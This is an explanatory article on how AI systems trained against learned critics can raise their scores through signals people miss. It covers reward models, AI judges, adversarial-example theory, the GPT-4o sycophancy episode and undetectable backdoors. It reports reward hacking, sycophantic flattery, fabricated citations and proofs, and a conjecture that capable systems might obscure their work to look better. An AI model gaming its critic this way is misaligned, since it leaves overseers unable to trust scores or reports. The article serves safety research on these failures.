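# When AI systems exploit learned critics through signals people cannot see

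## Learned critics and the ways people can miss what they reward

A learned critic is a trained model that scores the outputs of another AI system. Developers use the scores to train that system or to select or rank its outputs. Chatbots, image generators and programs that solve mathematics problems learn partly from such scores. The score only approximates something harder to measure, such as whether an answer helps the person who asked or whether a picture looks real. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without the improvement developers wanted it to measure.

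Plenty of reward hacking is easy to see. People complain, for instance, when a chatbot pads every reply to three times its useful length. But a model could also raise its score through a signal that people cannot perceive, understand or check, and the usual safeguard of looking at the outputs might not reveal the problem. Whether that happens depends on whether the critic has such a weakness, whether ordinary training leads the model to exploit it, and whether a person would notice. Evidence on one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a researcher with full access to a critic can often construct an input that fools it, but a normal training run may never produce a similar one.

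### Why developers replace human ratings

Developers use learned critics mainly because it would be too expensive to have people rate everything a system does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained Atari players and simulated robots by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a reward for what works. Such systems can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a model to the answers and used its output as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. A comparison took them 3 to 5 seconds on average, and an experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

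The same arithmetic applies to language models. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of AI graders for mathematics, each training run has 300 steps, each with 32 prompts and 8 answers per prompt, for a total of 76,800 answers to score. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, judging each answer once would take 64 to 107 hours without a break, and a page of algebra takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) puts the price of one human preference judgment at one dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and one from a frontier AI model at under one cent. At those prices, scoring the run would cost at least 76,800 dollars with human raters and less than 768 dollars with an AI rater.

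The cheaper ratings also go wrong in a different way. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over thousands of ratings, whereas a bias pushes the same way every time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as a sum:

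$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the AI grader's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the grader's biases (towards long answers, for example), and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking happens when training raises $B$ while real quality stays flat or falls. Outside an experiment nobody observes $r_{\text{true}}$, so people can't tell from a rising score alone which term caused it.

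### One turn of the training loop

The model in training is called the policy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop for ChatGPT, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are rated, and the model is updated to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

In an invented example, a prompt asks why leaves change colour in autumn, and the policy writes four answers. The critic scores them 2, 4, 4 and 6, for an average of 4. The training algorithm makes the answer that scored 6 more probable and the one that scored 2 less probable, and leaves the two average ones alone. The slightly changed policy then answers the next prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares answers within a group in this way. The policy therefore learns nothing from a group whose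 answers all get the same score, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks such groups as a statistic.

Lambert writes the update in a general form, which for a whole answer becomes

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy answers prompt $x$ with $y$. The term with $\nabla$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. $\Psi$ measures how good the answer was, from +2 for the best of the four above to −2 for the worst.

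$\Psi$ is a single number that doesn't indicate why an answer received it. If the best answer was the clearest and also happened to contain a semicolon, the update strengthens both clarity and semicolon use. Over many prompts, the accidental habits mostly cancel out because they appear in bad answers as often as in good ones. The habits that remain are the ones the critic's score depends on, whether or not the developers intended it to.

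### Kinds of critic

A reward model is a learned critic that developers train on human or AI preferences to give an output a numerical score. In the usual recipe, raters look at two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The model assigns scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, and its prediction of the rater's choice is

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the model predicts that the rater will prefer it about 88% of the time. Only the gap matters, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the raters' recorded choices. The raters don't explain their choices, and the model can use any pattern that helps predict them. This includes non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the right label but that a very small change to the input can reverse.

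An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt to grade or compare outputs, often against a written list of criteria. A discriminator is the critic in a generative adversarial network (GAN). It learns to tell real images from generated ones while an image generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. Learned quality metrics predict how good a picture or video will look to people.

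These learned critics all reduce a complicated judgment to very little output, often one number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of reward hacking on this compression. Many different model outputs must get the same score, and a valid proof and a fabricated one may be among them. If the fabricated proof is easier to produce, strong training pressure favours it.

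In actor-critic reinforcement learning, "critic" has an older meaning. It refers to a value estimator, which predicts how much reward is still to come from a half-finished attempt and so helps the algorithm tell a good step from a lucky one. The learned critics described here supply the reward that a value estimator predicts. One system can use both, as when Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari players with an actor-critic algorithm and took the reward from a separate model of human preferences.

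### Gradients, score-only search and the KL penalty

How easily training finds a critic's weak points depends on the information it gets. A gradient gives the direction to move each adjustable value and how strongly the result would respond. In a GAN, gradients flow from the discriminator back into the generator, so training can use the critic's internals to work out how each pixel should change to raise the score. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 adjustable values, and one gradient computation covers them all. Many changes that are each far too small to matter alone can add up to a large change in score.

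Score-only search works without that map. The simplest version is best-of-N sampling, which generates N outputs, scores them and keeps the top one. Reinforcement learning on text normally uses only the critic's score too, since the gradient in Lambert's formula runs through the policy and the critic contributes only $\Psi$. A signal has to appear in a sample by chance before training can strengthen it.

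Ordinary training can miss a weakness in a judge even when the weakness is huge. As a check on its method, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used a judge that accepted every answer lacking the box that normally marks a final result. Exploitation began at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. But a policy that had not been seeded with the behaviour produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and did not learn to exploit the judge.

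Developers also limit how far the policy may move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard reason, which is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The usual remedy is a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), a training cost that grows as the policy's outputs drift from those of its starting model. The policy then maximizes

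$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) \right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice the charge for each token (a word or piece of a word) is about $\beta$ times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one.

The KL penalty depends on how far the policy's probabilities move from the starting model's, not on what people can see. Suppose the starting model would write a certain gibberish token one time in a million and the policy now writes it 90% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities is 13.7. If the starting model chose evenly between "large" and "big" and the policy now picks "large" 90% of the time, the logarithm is only 0.6. The penalty therefore pushes hard against text that any reader would find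 bizarre and much more gently against a change in word choice that few readers would notice, though small shifts add up over a long answer. Lambert reports that most training on human feedback still uses a KL penalty as of 2026. Some experiments, including those in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, leave it out.

### Three ways to miss a rewarded signal

**The signal is too faint to perceive.** Suppose an image generator is trained against a learned quality metric that happens to respond to a fine checkerboard in which neighbouring pixels differ by one step of brightness out of 255. During training, the checkerboard appears in the generator's pictures and their average score rises from 6.1 to 7.4. A viewer comparing the old and new versions side by side cannot tell them apart.

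**People can see the signal but cannot tell that it raises the score.** For example, a summarizing model is trained against a reward model that, for no good reason, gives extra points to summaries with a year in the first sentence. Soon four in five summaries have a year there. An editor who reads twenty of them sees the years but doesn't find them unusual, because summaries often mention dates. To find the cause, someone would have to count the years across many outputs, or remove the year from a summary and score it again.

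**The person understands the signal but cannot check it.** An AI judge grades answers to questions about local history and gives higher marks to those that cite particular pages in parish registers. A human reviewer knows this and approves, because citing sources is good practice. But the registers are on paper in an archive two hundred miles away, and the reviewer has ten minutes per answer, so invented page numbers earn the same marks as real ones.

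The same signal can move from one of these groups to another, because whether people miss it depends on their tools and time as well as on the signal itself. Software that amplifies differences between images would expose the checkerboard, and a historian with a week to check the citations could catch the false ones.

Many known failures of critics belong to none of the three. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to search for unusual, low-quality answers that a reward model scores highly, and it exposed weaknesses in large, up-to-date reward models. In such cases the critic overlooks a fault, and if people can see that fault, anyone who reads the right sample will catch it. A critic that rewards a hidden signal is a different problem, because the outputs may look fine. The same output can have both an overlooked fault and a hidden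 signal.

People can also notice that quality has dropped without knowing why. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI later judged that a new reward signal in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably amplified the shift. Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, as did a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update, then began to roll it back within days. Conversely, a person may spot a rewarded habit, such as a fondness for bullet points, but be unable to say whether it makes the answers worse.

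### Why this matters for AI oversight

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023), the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI observed that most plans for making an AI system safe use other AI systems to train or check it. FAR.AI called the first the main system and the others helpers. Helpers include reward models and tools that search a finished model for hidden flaws. FAR.AI argued that all current machine-learning systems that do anything non-trivial have weaknesses that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit, and that training a main system to get a high score from a helper rewards it for exploiting that helper. This doesn't require intention, since the "adversary" may be just the training algorithm.

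FAR.AI rated several approaches by how able the main system would be to exploit its helper and how strong its incentive to do so would be. FAR.AI acknowledges that these ratings are subjective.

| Role of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that supplies the training score | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted oversight, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
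| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then amplification by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tool outside training | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system's ability to exploit a helper depends partly on its access to it. The main system may have only a rough idea of how the helper works, be able to query it, or have its full weights and code. Auditing tools are less vulnerable because they give no training signal, but FAR.AI warned that they can still create selection pressure indirectly. If developers abandon or adjust a training run whenever a system fails the audit, and then try again, they are selecting for systems that pass.

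Christiano and colleagues found that fresh human comparisons during training kept their systems from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. FAR.AI agreed that this helps but named two ways it can fail. The policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them, or the exploits may fool people too. Signals that people miss lead to the second failure, because raters can't correct a problem they don't see.

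FAR.AI acknowledged that much of its evidence might not carry over, since it came from image classifiers under artificial attack and from the game of Go, where its own researchers had beaten a superhuman program in 97% of games. It also thought that more capable systems might be robust by default, and gave a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before AI transforms society. Later experiments support FAR.AI's argument about incentives. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that AI judges of mathematics, prompted without worked examples, are easy to exploit with reinforcement learning. But the problems in that study came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, so an adult checking the work carefully could have caught the wrong answers.

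## Theory: why tiny changes can move a critic's score

People looking at a picture see shapes, textures and colours, and they overlook a difference of one brightness step in a single pixel. A critic computes its score from all the pixel values, so thousands of these differences can add up to a large change in the score. This can happen even if the critic only does addition.

### A weighted sum of pixels

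Suppose a critic scores colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image consists of 150,528 numbers, which here run from 0 to 1. The critic multiplies each number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results:

$$r(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i, \qquad n = 150{,}528$$

Every weight has size 0.001, and some are positive and some negative. Someone then changes each value by 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary image file. If each change follows the sign of its weight, every change raises the score, and the total shift is

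$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.59$$

If coin tosses decide the directions instead, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of $n$ random signs typically has a size of about $\sqrt{n}$, so the shift is only

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.0015$$

Both altered images differ from the original by one step at every value, yet the aligned shift is $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388, times the random one.

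How much 0.59 matters depends on the critic's scale. In the preference formula for reward models, two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 0.59 raises that to 64%, and moving every value by three steps instead of one raises it to 85%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this argument to explain why image classifiers fail on slightly altered pictures. If the largest change to any single value is fixed, the shift in the output grows in proportion to the number of values. The paper compares the effect to accidental steganography (hiding a message inside a picture), because a very weak signal can outweigh everything visible if it lines up with the model's weights.

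In general, the aligned shift is the step size times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the random shift is the step size times the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio of the aligned shift to the random shift is at most $\sqrt{n}$, which it reaches when all the weights are equal in size. If the critic used only 100 of the values, the ratio would be at most 10.

### Why noise is harmless and search is not

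The linear critic's gain from small changes is

$$\Delta r = n \, \varepsilon \, m \, (2p - 1)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of each change, $m$ is the size of each weight, and $p$ is the share of changes that go in the right direction. Random noise leaves $p$ very close to one half, which is why it does so little. But the share doesn't have to rise far. With 51% of the directions right, the score rises by 0.012, about eight times a typical random shift.

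A gradient gives all 150,528 directions in one computation, so $p$ reaches 1 immediately. Score-only search can also reach 1 by changing one value at a time and keeping each change that raises the score. But a single change moves the score by about 0.000004, so this works only if the critic reports very fine differences. If it rounds to one decimal place, almost every change appears to leave the score unchanged. Picking the best of many random patterns is far weaker, because each pattern doesn't build on earlier ones. The best of 256 would typically gain about 0.0043, less than 1% of the aligned shift.

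Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same asymmetry when they tried to make a handwritten-digit classifier more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misjudge them. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training on randomly perturbed digits left the error at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, while training on adversarial examples cut it to 17.9%. The random changes were as large as the adversarial ones but rarely pointed in a direction that much affected the network's output.

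Most real critics are neural networks, and the linear picture can be misleading about them. The best directions in a network depend on the image, whereas in a weighted sum the same pattern works on every image. A gain measured for a tiny step may also shrink or reverse for a larger one, instead of growing in proportion to the step. Goodfellow and colleagues found that estimates based on the weights overstate the damage an attacker can do to a deep network. When they penalized the first layer's weights to guard against the estimated damage, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck above 5% error on its training data, although the same type of network trained well against actual adversarial changes of size 0.25.

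Linearity isn't the whole cause either. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some adversarial examples work where a network is not even approximately linear, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The arithmetic leaves open why training would give a critic weights that respond to patterns people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues argued that it does so because such patterns help it predict the right answer. Their definitions start from an input $x$ with a label $y$ of +1 or −1, such as dog or cat. A feature $f$ is any function that turns the input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is *ρ-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if it goes along with the label on average:

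$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, y \cdot f(x) \,\right] \ge \rho$$

To define robustness, they let an adversary alter the input by any change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$, such as all changes below a certain size. A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still goes along with the label after the most damaging permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta) \,\right] \ge \gamma$$

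A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the definition of usefulness for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the robust definition for every $\gamma \ge 0$. For example, suppose a feature for ear shape has an average product with the label of 0.8, and permitted changes can lower that average by at most 0.1. The feature remains robustly useful at 0.7. A feature for fine fur texture averages 0.5, but permitted changes can lower its average by 2. The adversary can push it to −1.5, where the feature strongly indicates the wrong animal.

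Ordinary training for accuracy rewards a feature only for helping to predict the label, so a classifier has no reason to prefer the ears to the texture. The same is true of a reward model, where the label is the rater's choice. Suppose raters mostly prefer photographs from an expensive camera whose sensor leaves a grain too faint to see. The grain helps to predict their choices, so an image generator trained against this reward model could raise its score by adding the grain, without making its pictures look any more like the expensive camera's.

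"Non-robust" only roughly matches "invisible to people", because people choose the set of permitted changes, and no simple set matches human eyesight. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many of its values a lot, but few viewers would notice. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledged a loophole in the definitions, which is that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust. They argued that such mixtures could not explain their experiments, in which classifiers learned to recognize ordinary images from fragile features alone.

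### When the data and the eye measure distance differently

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a model simple enough to solve. Each example belongs to class $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ with equal probability, and its measurements follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y \cdot \mu_*, \Sigma_*)$$

The classes are centred at $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$ describes how much the measurements vary in each direction. The best guess at the class is the sign of $x^\top \Sigma_*^{-1} \mu_*$. Multiplying by $\Sigma_*^{-1}$ gives extra weight to directions in which the data hardly vary, where a small displacement carries a lot of information.

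In an invented example, a classifier uses two independent measurements. The first, a coarse, visible property, averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, a faint texture, averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best classifier's score is $x_1 + 40x_2$, which puts 40 times as much weight on the texture. It classifies 98.7% of examples correctly, compared with 84.1% for the coarse property alone. An average member of the positive class scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering its texture by 0.125 brings the score to zero, and lowering it any further changes the classification.

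By the data's own yardstick that change is large, at 2.5 standard deviations of the texture. In plain distance it is one sixteenth of the gap between the classes on the coarse property. Ilyas and colleagues use plain distance to stand for the human idea of a small change, and they showed that in this model the vulnerability comes entirely from the mismatch between the two yardsticks. The extra loss that an adversary can cause is

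$$\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I + (C\,\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\right)^2\right] - d$$

where $d$ is the number of measurements and $C$ sets how heavily the adversary pays for large changes. For a fixed total variance, the loss is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction. With two measurements, a total variance of 2 and $C = 10$, it is 0.47 if the variances are equal and 3.12 if they are 1.8 and 0.2.

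Robust training fits a classifier to the worst permitted version of each example. In the Gaussian model it learns the same class averages but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the permitted changes grow. The classifier then treats the texture as much noisier than it really is. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the weights on the coarse property and the texture become 0.84 and 0.85. Reversing an average example now takes a change of about 0.77 instead of 0.125, but accuracy drops from 98.7% to 86%. (The formula becomes exact only with many measurements, so these figures are an illustration.)

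Developers who want a critic without invisible weak points may therefore have to accept one that predicts human choices less well. Ilyas and colleagues noted that this trade-off isn't universal. In some very similar problems, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces an accurate, fragile one.

### Rival explanations

If the weak points come from predictive patterns in the data, critics trained separately on similar data should share many of them. A developer who used a second critic to check images the first had scored highly would then often get mistakenly high scores again.

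Other researchers blame accidents of a single trained model. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attributed the problem to overfitting. A classifier's boundary extends into regions with no training examples, where it can lie close to the real data. Better regularization, meaning training methods that discourage overfitting, might then remove the weak points. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fail to transfer to other models and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such accidents may occur, but argue that useful non-robust features are enough to keep models vulnerable even without such accidents.

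Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from a more ordinary failing, which is that classifiers make some mistakes on noisy images. Take a clean image $x_0$, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. For a linear model, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

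$$d(x_0, E) = -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $E$ is the set of errors and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. For small colour images with 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Spread evenly over all the values, a distance of 0.23 is about one brightness step each, while the noise averages around 25 steps. So a model that withstands heavy, visible grain 99% of the time can still fail on a change that nobody would see.

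The result doesn't depend entirely on linearity. By a theorem about Gaussian distributions, if a model of any structure errs on a share $\mu$ of noisy images, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary, like a linear model's, is the most robust shape possible for a given error rate. The theorem holds for any set of images, including those that a quality metric overrates by a full point. If 1% of the noisy versions of a picture fall in that set, an invisible change is enough to move at least half of the versions into it.

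Real networks came close to the linear prediction in most of Ford and colleagues' tests, though individual images could differ from it widely. One network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. When the researchers accepted any wrong label, they found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

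Ilyas and colleagues replied that this account explains one weakness by another and doesn't explain why models fail on noise. The explanations can all be partly true, but they suggest different remedies. A second, independently trained critic should catch exploits that rely on quirks of the first, but miss those that rely on patterns both learned from the data. If errors on noisy images are the cause, making critics more reliable on such images should also increase the smallest change needed to exploit them.

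A pattern may be predictive without being a real property of what the picture shows. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compared such features to lens flares, which can help with prediction even though the instrument creates them. Buckner argued that nobody yet has a systematic way to tell real features that humans can't perceive from artifacts of deep learning. For training against a critic, this distinction matters less than whether the pattern stays linked to quality once a policy learns to produce it for a higher score. Camera grain and lens flares would both lose that link.

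### Conditions that favour invisible signals

The formula $\Delta r = n\,\varepsilon\,m\,(2p-1)$ suggests when training should drift towards signals that people can't see.

Moving a critic's score this way requires outputs that can vary finely enough for many small changes to go unnoticed, as images, video and sound can. In text, every change replaces at least one whole token, and a reader can see it. A hidden signal in text therefore has to look like an ordinary choice, such as "large" instead of "big".

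The same invisible change raises the score more when the critic varies sharply, that is, when $m$ is large. If the weights in the linear example were 0.01 instead of 0.001, changing each value by one brightness step would raise the score by 5.9 points. With gradient access, the policy can find which way to move every value, including those whose individual effects are too small to measure from scores.

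Long optimization can partly make up for a lack of gradients, because each update to the policy retains some information from earlier samples. If the policy makes the easy, genuine improvements early in training, a growing share of the remaining gains in score may come from exploiting the critic's quirks.

These small gains accumulate if the critic never changes. Retraining it changes what the policy is optimizing for, but retraining on the old data could bring the same predictive patterns back. Fresh human comparisons of the policy's current outputs should work better, and they can help even if the raters don't perceive the signal. If the signal is a faint grain in pictures, for example, raters who can't see it will choose between grainy and clean pictures as if it weren't there, and a reward model refitted to those choices is less likely to reward it. This fails if every new picture has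 the grain, because the comparisons then contain no contrast to learn from.

The remaining condition is a weak tie to human-like outputs. A KL penalty is one such tie, and best-of-N sampling has one built in. Suppose every possible output has a rank $u$, from 0 for the starting model's worst to 1 for its best, as the critic scores them. One random sample is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of $n$ samples has probability density $n u^{n-1}$. Its KL divergence from the starting model is therefore

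$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Tied scores can only lower this value, so the formula gives an upper bound for any critic. For $n = 256$ the bound is 5.55 − 1.00 = 4.55, in units of natural logarithms. No output can become more than 256 times as likely as before, so the one-in-a-million gibberish token from the KL penalty example would stay below 0.03%.

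The bound protects much less against signals that the starting model already produces. If one picture in a hundred carries a faint checkerboard and the critic scores those pictures above all others, the highest-scoring of 256 pictures will have the checkerboard 92% of the time.

### Whether imperfect scoring makes reward hacking inevitable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) asks when a system can optimize an imperfect substitute for the true reward without ever doing worse on the true one. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, this is possible only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives a system nothing to learn from. With a finite set of policies, nontrivial safe substitutes always exist. The negative result therefore shows that an exploit exists among all possible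 policies, but not that a particular training run will reach one.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, made a stronger claim, that optimization itself leads to distortion. They adapted an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of a job that their employer can't measure. An output has $N$ separate qualities, the evaluation covers only $K$ of them, and the AI system divides a limited budget of effort among all $N$. Each quality has a true importance $w_i$, and each covered quality also has a reward weight $r_i$. The system behaves as if quality $i$ had the importance

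$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it} \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by goals the system has taken on as its own. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in the Gaussian model. Uncovered qualities always lose importance relative to covered ones. If effort has diminishing returns, the system puts too little into the uncovered qualities, and the true value of its work is lower than the same effort could have achieved.

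Suppose a report has two equally important qualities, clarity and accuracy, but the evaluation covers only clarity. With $w = r = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and quality equal to the square root of effort, the system puts 80 of its 100 units of effort into clarity and 20 into accuracy. The report's true value is about 5% lower than it would be with an even split, which is the best allocation.

Wang and Huang define a distortion index, $D_i = \tilde{w}_i / w_i$, which developers could estimate before deployment. In the example it is 1 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy. They also argue that the share of qualities that evaluators cover must shrink as AI systems gain tools, because the number of qualities that depend on how two tools interact grows faster than the number of tools. If every tool and every pair of tools adds one quality, and evaluators can cover five qualities per tool, they cover 50 of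 55 qualities with 10 tools and 500 of 5,050 with 100.

The theorem explains neglect better than it explains hidden signals. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, treats under-investment in unmeasured qualities and exploitation of a learned reward as separate mechanisms. In Wang and Huang's model, every dimension is something people value at least a little. An invisible checkerboard would fit only as a quality that people barely value but the reward weights substantially. Its distortion index would then be very high, for instance 50.5 with $w = 0.01$, $r = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. But a developer would have to know about the checkerboard to include it as a dimension.

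The claim that distortion is "inevitable" also depends on the assumption that evaluation misses some qualities entirely. Wang and Huang defend this assumption partly by arguing that a critic with a single score covers only one dimension, but a single score can respond to many qualities at once. In their equations, a score that gave each quality its true importance would cause no distortion. Learned critics fall short of that, but measurement is needed to show how far. Wang and Huang concede that the distortion shrinks if improving the rewarded qualities also improves the neglected ones.

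They also offer two conjectures, which they label as unproved. More capable systems produce outputs that are harder to assess, and past some threshold a system might gain more by making its work harder to evaluate than by improving it, so greater capability could leave people worse off.

### Weak points that inspection cannot find

Inspecting a critic before training against it may not reveal that slight input changes can move its score. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a dishonest trainer can give a classifier a hidden sensitivity to such changes that no efficient inspection will detect. This result concerns deliberate sabotage and does not imply that ordinary training creates such sensitivities. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied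 a simpler kind of sabotage, in which the attacker only tampers with training labels. In that case, a defender who can read the whole model and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that triggers the hidden behaviour. The result does not cover defenders without such examples, and it does not show that an inspector could tell a sabotaged model from a clean one.

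The cryptographic assumptions remained unbroken at the start of December 2026. The proof for inspectors who can only query the classifier relies on secure digital signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the result for inspectors who can read every weight only for certain simple kinds of model. One version of that proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in general. Another assumes that it is hard to find a large group of mutually connected points planted in a random network.

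In November 2026 Anthropic reported a new quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the algorithm exploits the special structure of one family of lattices. Anthropic found no faster attack on unstructured lattices, which the backdoor proof relies on, and CIRG judged that Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case that unstructured lattices are secure. The new attack on the current lattice-based signature standard would take vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) concludes that lattice-based cryptography remains unbroken.

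## Experiments on image classifiers: predictive patterns people cannot see

If classifiers are fragile because they use predictive patterns that people can't see, then removing those patterns from the training data should make a classifier less fragile. A classifier trained on almost nothing but those patterns should also recognize ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues tested both predictions, mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, such as cat, deer and airplane. Random guessing would get 10% right.

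### Images stripped to robust features

Nobody can delete a feature from a photograph directly, so the researchers used a classifier as a filter. They first produced a robust classifier by adversarial training, that is, by training it on adversarial examples. Then they rebuilt every training picture so that it contained mainly what this classifier responds to. For a picture of a frog, they did the following:

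1. They took another training picture at random, perhaps of a truck.
2. They adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps until the robust classifier's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the frog.
3. They labelled the result "frog".

The starting picture is unrelated to the label, so any remaining trace of the truck doesn't help predict "frog" across the set. The researchers trained a new classifier in the ordinary way on the rebuilt pictures and tested it on the normal test set. As a control, they rebuilt the pictures again using an ordinary classifier as the filter.

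The table shows the share of test pictures that each classifier labelled correctly, with and without an adversary altering the pictures. A change of size 0.5 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about two brightness steps.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
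| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt with the robust filter | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt with the ordinary filter | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust pictures gave a partly robust classifier, so the training method can't be the whole cause of fragility. The control rules out the rebuilding procedure as the source of the improvement. Networks of a different design gave the same results, so the rebuilt pictures probably didn't just encode the first classifier's weights.

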